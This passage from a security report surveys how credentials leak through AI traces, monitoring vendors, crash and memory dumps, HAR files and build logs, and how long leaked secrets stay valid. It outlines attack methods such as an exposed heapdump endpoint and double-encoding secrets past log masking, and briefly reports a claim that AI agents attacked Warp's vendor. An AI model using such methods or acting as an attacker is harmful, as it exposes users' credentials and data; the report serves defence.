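Fireworks also held chat transcripts from Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion's Insights feature, which shows customers how they use AI, used Fireworks to classify conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion (2026) estimates that the incident affected less than 1% of workspaces. For the vast majority of these workspaces, the transcripts had no label identifying the author or the workspace. None of the transcripts contained tool call results.

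The lack of tool results probably prevented many credential leaks. In the Google Workspace skill described earlier, for example, the user's tokens appeared in a tool result. The missing labels help with privacy but do little to protect credentials, since a bearer token works whether or not the thief knows whose it is. People may have typed or pasted secrets into the chat, so Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to rotate any password or key they had given its assistant. Notion has not reported any use of these credentials.

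Such a warning can take days to reach the people who need it, as it did in Notion's case. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks said that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all. It confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion contacted customers the next day. An attacker can test a key within minutes of finding it, but a customer who had pasted one into the chat heard about the theft a week after Fireworks first warned Notion. Deleting the data did not affect copies that the intruders already had.

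Even less is public about a theft at Warp, which makes the terminal whose traffic Speedscale inspected. Warp learned on October 23, 2026, that someone was exploiting a vendor in its infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026), which relays reporting by BleepingComputer, identifies agent traces and user telemetry as the data at risk. Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, estimated that the attack affected roughly 1% of users. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой*, calculates that this is about 8,000 people, because Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users.

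By October 28, Warp had not named the vendor or said whether the data included source code, prompts or credentials. Lloyd said Warp had detected the operation within hours. Preliminary findings suggested that the attacker was a coordinated group of AI agents, but Warp had published no technical evidence for this.

In April, Speedscale found Warp collecting command output, which can contain credentials, but it is unknown whether the attacked vendor held this data. Users who had turned telemetry off cannot be sure they were safe. Antipov notes that switching off analytics does not remove every log because, according to Warp's documentation, cloud conversations and agent runs need their own stored records.

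In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. Wiz first found around 30 public subdomains, most of them harmless, and then looked beyond the usual web ports (numbered entry points on a server). Two unusual ports led to the database, which ran on ClickHouse, a system companies often use to store logs. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz found the database "within minutes" of starting its investigation.

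Anyone on the internet could query the database from a page in the browser. Wiz listed its tables and found one named `log_stream`, with more than a million entries dating from January 6. Its columns included span names that referred to DeepSeek's internal services, and log text that contained chat histories and API keys in readable form. The shop agent's traces go to the same kind of observability store.

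Outsiders also had full control over the database's operations. Depending on how it was configured, an attacker could have used it to read files and passwords from the server itself. Wiz did not try this, for ethical reasons, and only listed what was there. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz does not say whose API keys the logs contained, whether the keys still worked, or whether anyone else had found the database first.

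### Keys that a monitoring vendor holds

Any credentials in the recorded text in these stores were there by accident, but a monitoring vendor may also hold credentials on purpose. Customers often want a second model to grade the first model's answers, for example to check whether a support assistant follows the refund policy. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the monitoring software has to call a model to run such a test, and needs an API key to do so.

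In May 2026, hackers got into an AWS (Amazon's cloud service) account belonging to Braintrust, which sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications. This probably gave them access to the keys that Braintrust's customers use to call AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered the breach on May 4, after a report of suspicious behavior, and emailed customers the next day.

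In a notice quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026), Braintrust confirmed that the incident affected one customer and said three others had reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers. It had found no broader exposure, but recommended that all customers rotate the organization-level keys they used with Braintrust. The spikes could mean someone was running models at the customers' expense, though Braintrust was still investigating them.

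Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of the security company Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that every evaluation, monitoring and gateway tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse". The description fits vendors that store customers' keys, since a single break-in can affect many companies. It applies to a vendor that receives only traces only if those traces contain credentials.

An attacker can use stolen model keys to run models at the victim's expense. OpenCode, an AI coding platform, disclosed in October 2026 that intruders had obtained API keys that users had stored with it for outside model providers. According to Bot Mutiny, this affected about 1.4% of users, some of whom faced unauthorized charges of up to $1,700. Some model keys also give access to data. For example, an attacker could use a stolen OpenAI key that permits trace export to reach a second store of traces,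 though none of the companies has reported that this happened.

An intruder stole 29 of Comet's own OpenAI and Anthropic keys between October 24 and 26. Comet makes the monitoring and evaluation platform Opik, and the intruder entered some of its internal test workspaces with a user key from an inactive account without administrator rights. Opik hid saved model keys on screen, but a flaw in its model provider settings let the intruder extract them.

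Comet has not described the exact method, but Brinsa infers it from the fix. Opik's settings store both a key and the address Opik sends it to. An intruder who could change the address to their own server without re-entering the key would receive the key with Opik's next request. With the fix, Opik asks for the key again whenever the address changes. Masking the key in the dashboard would not prevent this attack, because the intruder never needs to see the key.

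Comet, which sells monitoring, learned of the theft from an AI provider. Based on a review of its access logs, Comet says the intruder did not reach customer data or customers' own model keys.

The table sorts the thefts and exposures by the kind of credential involved. Cursor appears in both middle columns because the attacker first used a key that Fireworks held for its work and then credentials from the traces.

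| Case | Credentials recorded in traces, logs or chats | Credentials a vendor held for its work | Still unknown from the public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, October–November 2026 | Yes, and the attacker used them | Yes: Fireworks' key to the bucket | When the attacker copied the bucket; which tools the credentials opened |
| Notion, November 2026 | Possible, if users pasted them | None reported | Whether the transcripts contained working credentials |
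| Warp, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | The vendor; the contents of the traces |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Yes: API keys in plain text | None reported | Whose keys they were; whether anyone took them |
| Braintrust, May 2026 | None reported | Yes: customers' model keys | How the hackers entered the AWS account; whether they read customers' traces |
| Comet, October 2026 | None reported | Yes: 29 of Comet's own model keys | How the intruder got the inactive account's key |

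After a theft, keys that a vendor stored on purpose are much easier to deal with than credentials in recorded text, which someone first has to find. Braintrust knew which organizations had stored a key and could tell all of their administrators what to replace. Cursor searched the stolen traces for keys, sent team administrators lists of the specific ones to rotate, and asked the issuing services to revoke them. Notion gave its customers the transcripts and left them to check what they had pasted.

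Before a theft, a company can protect passwords in its traces more easily than the keys it gives its monitoring vendor. It can remove a password from a trace without making the trace much less useful for debugging. But it cannot redact a key that the vendor needs to call a model, so it can only limit what that key can do.

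## What do crash dumps, memory dumps and support files expose?

Software can remove passwords from a trace by checking the fields where they usually appear. A memory dump is much harder to clean because it has no such fields and a secret can be anywhere in it. The Hermes request dumps were narrower, since each contained a single failed request.

A crash dump can expose secrets even if a company encrypts them on disk and in transit. A program has to decrypt a password into its memory before logging in with it, or a key before signing with it. It does the same with messages it indexes and prompts it processes. *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide from the makers of the AI serving software vLLM, explains that the operating system can save a dump when a program crashes. That dump contains the decrypted copies, and may also contain secrets the program had finished using, because programs usually release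 memory without erasing it.

Support files can expose secrets for a similar reason. The customer does not know which detail will explain the fault, so the vendor asks for a recording of everything.

### The crash dump that Microsoft never found

The most cited case of a key leaking through a crash dump is also the least certain. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Secretary of Commerce and the US ambassador to China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

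The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token for that user and signs it with such a key, and the mail service checks the signature. A stolen token opens one account, whereas the signing key let the group make tokens for anyone. Microsoft intended this key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks let the group use it to open business and government accounts too.

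According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), the system that signs consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and saved a dump. Microsoft's dumps normally leave out sensitive data, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) left the signing key in, and the company's credential scanners missed it. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable way the group got the key.

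On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It also said the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had earlier described moving dumps out as consistent with its standard process, but now said only that its rules had not prohibited this at the time and that they do today.

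Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that it had realized soon after publication that its account was inaccurate, but it did not publish the correction until months later, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. By then, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft. They ranged as far as an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and an attacker with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key and had no evidence that the key was ever in a dump.

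The case is therefore good evidence of how much access one signing key can give, and of how long a forgotten key can stay valid. Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. But it rotated consumer keys by hand, stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process, and had no alert for old keys that were still active. Microsoft also had no rule against taking dumps out of its highly isolated signing system.

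Microsoft's leading hypothesis in March 2024 was still that the key left the signing environment through an operational error and that the group found it in a debugging environment. The incident is not evidence that anyone has stolen a key from a crash dump, though nobody has ruled that out. Articles that repeat the September 2023 account without the correction wrongly present a hypothesis as a finding.

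Microsoft could not confirm or refute a theft from the debugging environment, partly because its retention policy had left it without the relevant logs. By contrast, the State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion through a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided at the time only with a premium license. Deleting old records reduces what both thieves and investigators can find.

### An open address for memory dumps

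An intruder definitely took dumps from TeleMessage. The company sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that send a copy of each message to an archive. Banks and government agencies use such archives to comply with record-keeping rules. TeleMessage became widely known in 2025, when a photograph showed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using its version of Signal.

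The archive server used Spring Boot, a common framework for Java programs. Its Actuator component provides web addresses for monitoring and managing a running program. The `/heapdump` address returns a copy of the heap, the part of memory where a Java program keeps its working data. NVD's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that TeleMessage had left this address exposed. Lee (2025), in *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked*, explains that the hacker found it with a tool that quickly searches a website for publicly available resources. The hacker said the whole effort took 15 to 20 minutes.

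On May 4, 2025, the hacker loaded the address repeatedly and received a new dump each time. Lee (2025), in *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more*, analyzed the 2,729 files (384 GB). Lee used `strings`, a standard tool that extracts readable text from any file, and then wrote software to pick out the complete records. These records included 60,012 messages, 36,388 of them in plain text, and 44,503 senders and recipients. Each dump yielded about 22 messages on average, so a single download would have revealed little.

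These counts are approximate because some duplicates remain and Lee ignored records that broke off in the middle. The dumps also contained only what was passing through the server that day, often one message from a group chat without the rest of the conversation. Lee marked the other 23,624 messages as encrypted. Data stays encrypted in a dump if the program handles it without decrypting it, which may be what happened with these messages.

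Lee and Cox (2025) report in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* that the hacker also found user names and passwords for TeleMessage's administration panel in the dumps and logged in with them. One screenshot from the panel showed contact details of US Customs and Border Protection officials, with a counter indicating as many as 747 entries. Lee separately found private keys in the dumps.

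The same weakness can affect the observability pipeline itself. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48927* lists a public post about a similar `/heapdump` address in Zipkin versions up to 3.5.1. Zipkin is a program for storing and searching traces, so a dump from it could contain whatever traces it was handling at the time, along with its own passwords.

### Browser recordings sent to a help desk

Okta runs login systems for other companies. When a customer reports a problem with a web page, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the browser's traffic with the site. The recording can include the session cookie, a bearer token that the browser sends with each request to keep the user logged in.

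From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to Okta's support system, where customers uploaded these files. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, and used session tokens from them to take over sessions at five. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, according to The Record. The support system was separate from the service that handles logins, as Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, had stressed in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023), but this did not protect the five customers because their tokens worked on the login service.

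The intruder had logged in with the password of a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Okta thinks the password most likely leaked through a break-in to that Google account or to the employee's personal device.

BeyondTrust (2023), a security company and one of the five, reported that one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file on October 2 at the request of Okta's support staff. Within 30 minutes, someone was using the session cookie in that file from an IP address in Malaysia. The administrator's account required FIDO2, a strong form of login, but the cookie came from a session that had already passed that check. BeyondTrust's rules blocked the intruder from the administration page because the request did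 not come from a company device. The intruder then used Okta's programming interface, which those rules did not cover, to create an account called `svc_network_backup` that resembled the company's real service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before the intruder could use it.

BeyondTrust warned Okta the same day, and another customer, 1Password, had already reported suspicious activity on September 29. Okta initially suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. It then overlooked the downloads for 14 days because its investigators were checking the log entries created when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had opened files from the Files tab, which creates a different kind of entry. The investigators found the intruder's account on October 16, using an IP address that BeyondTrust had given them.

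Okta disabled the account on October 17 and revoked the tokens in the files it knew had been stolen. Its logs were missing the intruder's final hours, so it did not find more stolen files and revoke their tokens until October 19. On October 18, the intruder used a token taken from Okta to enter systems at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. The token was probably in one of the files Okta had missed.

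The theft also led to an intrusion at Cloudflare. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, write that the company replaced nearly all of the thousands of credentials leaked in the Okta breach, but left out one token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused. A month later, the intruder used these four credentials to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code system. The intruder viewed 120 code repositories and prepared copies of 76, which Cloudflare treated as stolen. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials. Prince and colleagues trace the four credentials to the Okta breach but not specifically to a HAR file, so this intrusion is weaker evidence about support recordings than BeyondTrust's account.

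### Secrets printed into build logs

The files at TeleMessage and Okta existed for ordinary debugging. In March 2025, an attacker deliberately copied memory and extracted the contents through build logs.

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automatically building and testing software. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which receives the passwords and keys the job needs. Developers can add ready-made steps, also called actions, written by other people. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a code change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

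The attacker used a token that allowed changes to the action to redirect all of its version tags to malicious code. Any project that referred to the action by version number then ran that code in its next build. The code copied the runner's memory, searched it for values labeled `isSecret: true`, encoded them twice and printed them in the build log. The runner labels secrets so that it can hide them in logs, and the attacker's code used the label to find them. The encoding probably kept the runner from hiding the values, since a filter looking for the original text would not match them. On a public project, anyone could read the log and decode them. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets.

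The number of actual leaks was far below 23,000. GitGuardian examined the build histories of public repositories that had used the action:

| What GitGuardian counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflow runs during the attack | 1,104 |
| Runs that showed signs of the malicious code | 276 |
| Secrets exposed | 603 |
| Of these, temporary GitHub tokens | 466 (77%) |
| Secrets it could confirm as valid when it tested them | 1% |

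Owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the true total may be higher. The security company Endor Labs separately counted 218 repositories that leaked secrets, SecurityWeek reported. Most of the secrets were again short-lived tokens.

The temporary tokens expire when the job ends or within 24 hours, which explains much of the low validity rate. The other 137 secrets included AWS keys, personal GitHub tokens and credentials for cloud.gov, a US government hosting service. If all the valid secrets were among these 137, about 4% of them still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Many owners had evidently replaced their keys by then, but the attacker could have tried them earlier.

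GitGuardian suspected that the attacker was after one particular project, because printing secrets in thousands of separate logs is a slow way to collect tokens that expire within hours. Unit 42 found that the initial target was the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, specifically agentkit, its framework that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. On March 14, less than two hours before the wider attack, the attacker obtained a token with permission to change agentkit's code. Coinbase escaped further damage because the attacker could not use its secrets or publish altered packages.

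The attacker had also used this method to reach tj-actions. A tampered action from another project, reviewdog, ran in one of tj-actions' own builds and exposed a personal access token belonging to its automated maintenance account, which let the attacker alter changed-files. Unlike in the Storm-0558 case, there is firm evidence here that someone used a credential from a build machine's memory to get into the next system.

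### What an AI server holds in memory

An inference server is a program that runs a model and answers requests. vLLM, a widely used open-source example, divides this work between two kinds of process. *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture* describes a front-end process that communicates with clients and converts text into tokens and back, and an engine process that schedules requests and runs the model on the graphics processors (GPUs). The weights are mainly in GPU memory, which has separate dump tools. The requests also pass through host memory, the computer's main memory.

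This design suggests what a host-memory dump would likely contain, but this is an inference, not the result of inspecting one. The front end receives the whole request, so its memory would contain prompts and replies as text, and the API key in the header if the server requires one. The engine works with prompts as token numbers, which anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn back into text. The tokenizer is public for open-weight models.

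Both processes may also contain the operator's own credentials. Operators often supply a model download token or a cloud storage key through environment variables, which a child process normally inherits. The engine also caches the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, and can reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This cache is normally in GPU memory, but an operator can move part of it to host memory to save space. It contains numbers derived from users' text, not the text itself.

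vLLM logs much less when its engine fails. The code in its documentation logs the engine's configuration, the scheduler's current work and some statistics. The developers left out prompts and token IDs to keep sensitive data out of production logs, and for large arrays of numbers the code records only properties such as their size. A crash log that a user posted in the forum thread *Help with vLLM crashes* gives a request's identifier and the length of its prompt, 83,338 tokens, but none of the prompt. It also includes the request's sampling settings, which can contain short text that a customer supplied, such as a phrase at which the model should stop.

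| Data | Likely place in host memory | In vLLM's crash message? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies as text | Front end | No |
| Caller's API key | Front end | No |
| Prompts as token numbers | Front end and engine | Only the length |
| Operator's tokens in environment variables | Either process, if supplied this way | No |
| Model name, file path and settings | Front end and engine | Yes |

The last row is still true of fairly recent versions. *vLLM 多节点的PD分离部署*, a Chinese-language forum thread about running vLLM on several machines, includes a log from version 0.20.1 that shows the full path of the model's folder. This reveals little because the model is public, but if it were private, a reader of the log would learn where to look for the weights. The owners of both logs posted them on a public forum to get help, much as Okta's customers uploaded recordings to get a fault fixed.

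vLLM's restraint applies only to the messages it writes itself. Most errors in a Python program, including many in vLLM, produce a log message and no memory dump. But if a lower-level fault kills the process, the operating system may save all of its host memory, depending on how the operator has configured the machine. A dump of the engine alone would not include the front end's memory, so it would probably contain token numbers but not the callers' API keys. A dump of the front end could contain both. vLLM's logging settings have no effect on either kind of dump, so an operator has to disable or restrict them in the operating system.

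## How often do secrets leak, and how long do they stay valid?

The attacker in the Cursor incident found working credentials in traces that were mostly at least ten months old. Other thieves' chances of doing the same depend on how often records contain secrets and how long those secrets keep working. Trace stores are private, so nobody has measured either well for telemetry, and most of the evidence comes from public code and websites.

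### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the best-known count, found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company's software identifies just over half of them by format, such as the opening characters of a provider's API key. It uses machine learning to find the rest, such as passwords and private keys. GitGuardian counts every match for formats that are hard to mistake, but when a detector often raises false alarms, it counts a secret only if it worked when it first appeared. The total therefore includes strings that are very likely credentials, many of which may no longer have worked.

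The growth rate depends on which GitGuardian count for 2024 is used. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reported 23.8 million secrets, which would make the increase only 21%. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and rerun it on data back to 2021, and the 34% increase implies a revised 2024 total of about 21.4 million. The 34% figure is the better comparison because it uses the same filter for both years. GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* reports more than 39 million for 2024, almost twice GitGuardian's revised figure, so the two companies' totals are only loosely comparable.

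Public commits also rose by 43%, to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

GitGuardian linked 1,275,105 of the secrets, about 4.5% of the total, to AI services. That is 81% more than in 2024 and includes 113,000 keys for DeepSeek. Some of this growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. Leaked keys for Weights & Biases, which companies use to record training runs, rose by 114%, and such a key can give direct access to stored telemetry.

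GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 in December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. The annual and monthly figures are inconsistent, because the annual average of 32 per 1,000 is higher than the highest month, and GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. From April, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as others, which gave each one more room for a secret, but this difference had also disappeared by December. The 3.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often coding agents leak secrets now.

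Developers now also put keys in the configuration files that connect agents to tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for these connections, and the setup guides for popular MCP tools often show an API key written directly in the configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid when found.

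### Secrets inside companies

A company's trace store is more like its private repositories and chat channels than public code, because employees don't expect outsiders to read it. GitGuardian, which scans such internal systems for its customers, found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the internal repositories belong to businesses, while the public ones include many small personal projects that don't need credentials.

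Of the internal incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% occurred entirely outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. 68% were only in code, and 4% were in both. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code. GitGuardian says people often paste keys into a chat or ticket during urgent troubleshooting. They probably also copy logs and traces into the same tickets.

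Automatic testing cannot identify all of a company's dangerous leaked secrets. A scanner can check with OpenAI's API whether an OpenAI key works, but it usually cannot test a password for a company's own database. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the critical secrets in its customers' open incidents have no automatic test, so a team that fixes only secrets confirmed to work would miss them.

This percentage relies on GitGuardian's own risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, with 85 or higher counted as critical. GitGuardian promotes this kind of scoring as an alternative to relying on tests, so it benefits from a high figure. On the same scale, more than 92% of the 1.3 million untestable secrets scored below high risk, while 17,000 were critical and another 80,000 were high risk.

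In November 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analyzed the data stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were automated build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build output and tool caches.

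### The secrets that leaked in 2022

GitGuardian retests old leaks each year. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. (SC Media's figure of 64%, quoted earlier, comes from the second test and so describes January 2026, not 2025.)

Out of every 70 secrets that had survived until January 2025, about six stopped working during the following year. That is about 9% of the survivors. If the same share were to stop working every year, the number of working secrets would fall by half in

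ln 2 ÷ ln(70 ÷ 64) ≈ 7.7 years

This half-life of seven to eight years is a rough estimate because it is sensitive to rounding in GitGuardian's published figures. If the true values were 69.5% and 64.5%, for example, the half-life would be more than nine years.

The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. Secrets from the middle of 2022 were about two and a half years old in January 2025, and 30% had been revoked by then. That is about 13% a year, so revocation had already slowed by 2025.

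One reason is that the secrets most likely to be revoked leave the group first. GitGuardian could include a secret only if it could test the secret automatically and the secret passed that test in 2022, which excludes keys that their owners had revoked within minutes. Others became invalid over the next few years. Many of the remaining secrets probably belong to people who never noticed the leak, have abandoned the project, or fear that replacing the key will break something.

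The half-life therefore does not apply to a key that leaks today. GitHub now passes many recognizable keys to the companies that issued them, which can revoke them or warn the owner. Some newer credentials also expire on their own. A key that leaks now is thus more likely to be harmless after a week, but if it is still valid after a year, it may last about as long as those leaked in 2022.

### What owners do after a warning

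Researchers who monitored GitHub in 2018 saw owners remove 19% of newly leaked secrets from their current files within 16 days, most of them on the first day. None of these owners also erased the secret from the repository's history. The study tracked only whether secrets were still visible, and a key that is no longer visible may still work.

A later study, Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, followed 10,000 working secrets that developers had committed to public GitHub repositories in September and October 2023. After 31 days, 74% still worked. Owners who revoked a key usually did so in the first three days. The data cover only one month, so they don't show that the other keys were "never" revoked, as the title claims.

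Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for keys. They used records of pages as a browser had loaded them in September 2025, because software often inserts a key only when it builds the finished site. They then tested keys for 14 services with harmless requests, such as asking AWS which account a key belonged to, and found 1,748 working credentials. Older copies of the same pages showed that the credentials had been public for an average of 12 months.

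The researchers then emailed the owners, and managed to reach about 71% of the affected sites. They checked every day for two weeks whether each key was still on the page and whether it still worked, and checked once more on day 172. After two weeks, owners had removed half of the exposed keys from their pages but revoked only 26%. The number of working keys fell from 1,175 to 865, and then to 660 by day 172. (The test started with fewer than 1,748 keys, probably in part because three of the services blocked the researchers' requests.)

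The response slowed after the first two weeks. At the initial pace, half of the working keys would have been gone in about a month, but at the later pace it would have taken about 13 months to halve the remainder.

Revocation rates also varied by service. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within two weeks, but only one key each for Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly.

Cursor kept its traces in a cloud storage bucket. In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) examined publicly accessible buckets and found 215 working secrets. With help from a volunteer security organization, they reported 160 of these to the owners, who acted on 95 over the next five months. Owners fixed 54 of the 95 within about a day of the warning, but 28 took 20 days or longer.

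In 25 of the 95 cases, the owner restricted access to the file or bucket but did not revoke the secret. One government organization had exposed AWS credentials that opened 230 other buckets. It restricted access to the file the day after the warning, but the file was public again within a week. The organization restricted access again but still did not revoke the credentials.

El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that owners hesitate to revoke a leaked key because several production systems may use it, and revoking it could take those systems down. Some of the website owners who replied to Demir and colleagues gave a different reason. They thought the key was safe to publish because it could only read data or had few permissions. When the researchers followed up, several of these owners learned that their keys allowed more than they had thought.

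Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes an even weaker response on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller competitors of GitHub. In autumn 2025, the company found more than 22,000 working secrets and reported them to users and service providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. In a third of the repositories with working secrets, someone had replaced the secret in the current file, but it remained in the project's history.

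These secrets had accumulated over 16 years, so owners or issuers had already had years to revoke many of them. Truffle Security found that owners or issuers were about four times as likely to revoke an AWS key on GitHub as one on the other two platforms. It attributes the difference to GitHub's program that passes leaked keys to their issuers.

| Source | Working secrets at the start | Did the owners get a warning? | Share still working |
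|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 on GitHub | Not stated | 74% after 31 days |
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 on websites | Yes, most sites | 74% after 14 days, 56% after 172 days |
| El Yadmani and colleagues | 160 in open buckets | Yes | 56% after up to five months |
| Truffle Security | More than 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket | Yes, according to the company | 80.9% after six months |
| GitGuardian | Secrets on GitHub confirmed in 2022 | Some, by automatic email | Nearly 70% in January 2025, just over 64% in January 2026 |

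The two academic studies found secrets in different places and reported them in different ways, but in both, 56% of the secrets still worked after about five months. GitGuardian and Truffle Security also report slow revocation. Both companies sell secret scanners, but neither academic group does, so a sales interest alone doesn't explain the finding.

### A median of 94 days

Verizon's *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025), from the telecommunications company's yearly study of data breaches, gives a widely quoted median of 94 days for owners to remediate secrets leaked in GitHub repositories. This seems to conflict with GitGuardian's finding that most of its secrets from 2022 still work, because it would mean that half of all leaks are fixed in about three months.

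The summary does not define remediation, which could include removing a secret from a file without revoking it. The median would also be shorter if Verizon excluded secrets that nobody fixed.

How long a leaked secret stays valid also depends on its type. According to Entro's *Key Takeaways from Verizon's 2025 DBIR*, a summary by another security vendor, 39% of the secrets in Verizon's data belonged to web applications, and 66% of those were JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), or about a quarter of all the secrets. Websites often use JWTs to keep users logged in. The tokens usually contain an expiry date, so many stop working without any action from the owner.

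Verizon's and GitGuardian's figures are compatible even if both measure revocation correctly. Suppose 100 working secrets leak on the same day. Sixty belong to attentive owners or expire soon, and the number still working halves every 38 days. For the other 40, it halves every 7.7 years. The split and the 38 days are invented to match Verizon's median, and the 7.7 years come from GitGuardian's data.

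| Time since the leak | Fast group still working | Slow group still working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 94 days | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| 1 year | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 years | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 years | 0 | 28 | 28 |

In this example, half of the secrets stop working within 94 days, which matches Verizon's figure. Of those that still work after a year, only about 9% stop working in the next year, as GitGuardian found. A company's traces from last year can therefore still be dangerous. A thief who steals them after a year finds 37 working secrets, and one who waits another year finds 33.

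Even a much shorter median would be too long for a secret that is already public. Truffle Security put decoy AWS keys in public repositories and counted 43 uses on GitHub and two on GitLab in the first hour, but none on Bitbucket in 48 hours. Some of those uses may have come from security companies rather than criminals. Secrets in a private trace store don't face this constant scanning unless someone steals the traces.

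### From matches to real risks

A scanner's first count can be far higher than the number of working secrets. In the website study, the scanner flagged about two million possible credentials, but only 0.09% worked. About 98% of the rejected ones came from a single pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matched the tracking codes and file fingerprints that many websites contain. For Telegram, whose tokens have an unusual format, 85% of the matches worked. A low validity rate can therefore mean that owners revoke their keys quickly or that the scanner's pattern is too broad.

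The same problem affects counts of leaks by agents. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes an automated search of the skill marketplace ClawHub that flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the total, because their code might print a secret. The researchers checked all 433 that had signs of a credential near the print command, and only 22 printed one. The others printed things like a server's address or the name of a credential. In a random sample of 100 from the remaining 2,075, six leaked a secret, which suggests about 125 more.

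Together, that would be about 0.3% of the skills on ClawHub. Chen and colleagues, who ran the skills instead of only reading their code, found this kind of leak in about 2% of their sample from another marketplace. Some secrets appear only when a skill runs, so the true rate on ClawHub may be higher than 0.3%, but it is probably well below the 5% that the first search flagged.

Large companies also get many false alarms about secrets in their own code. GitHub staff closed about 18,000 alerts in the company's repositories in a few days because the supposed secrets were in test repositories, had never worked and matched known test patterns.

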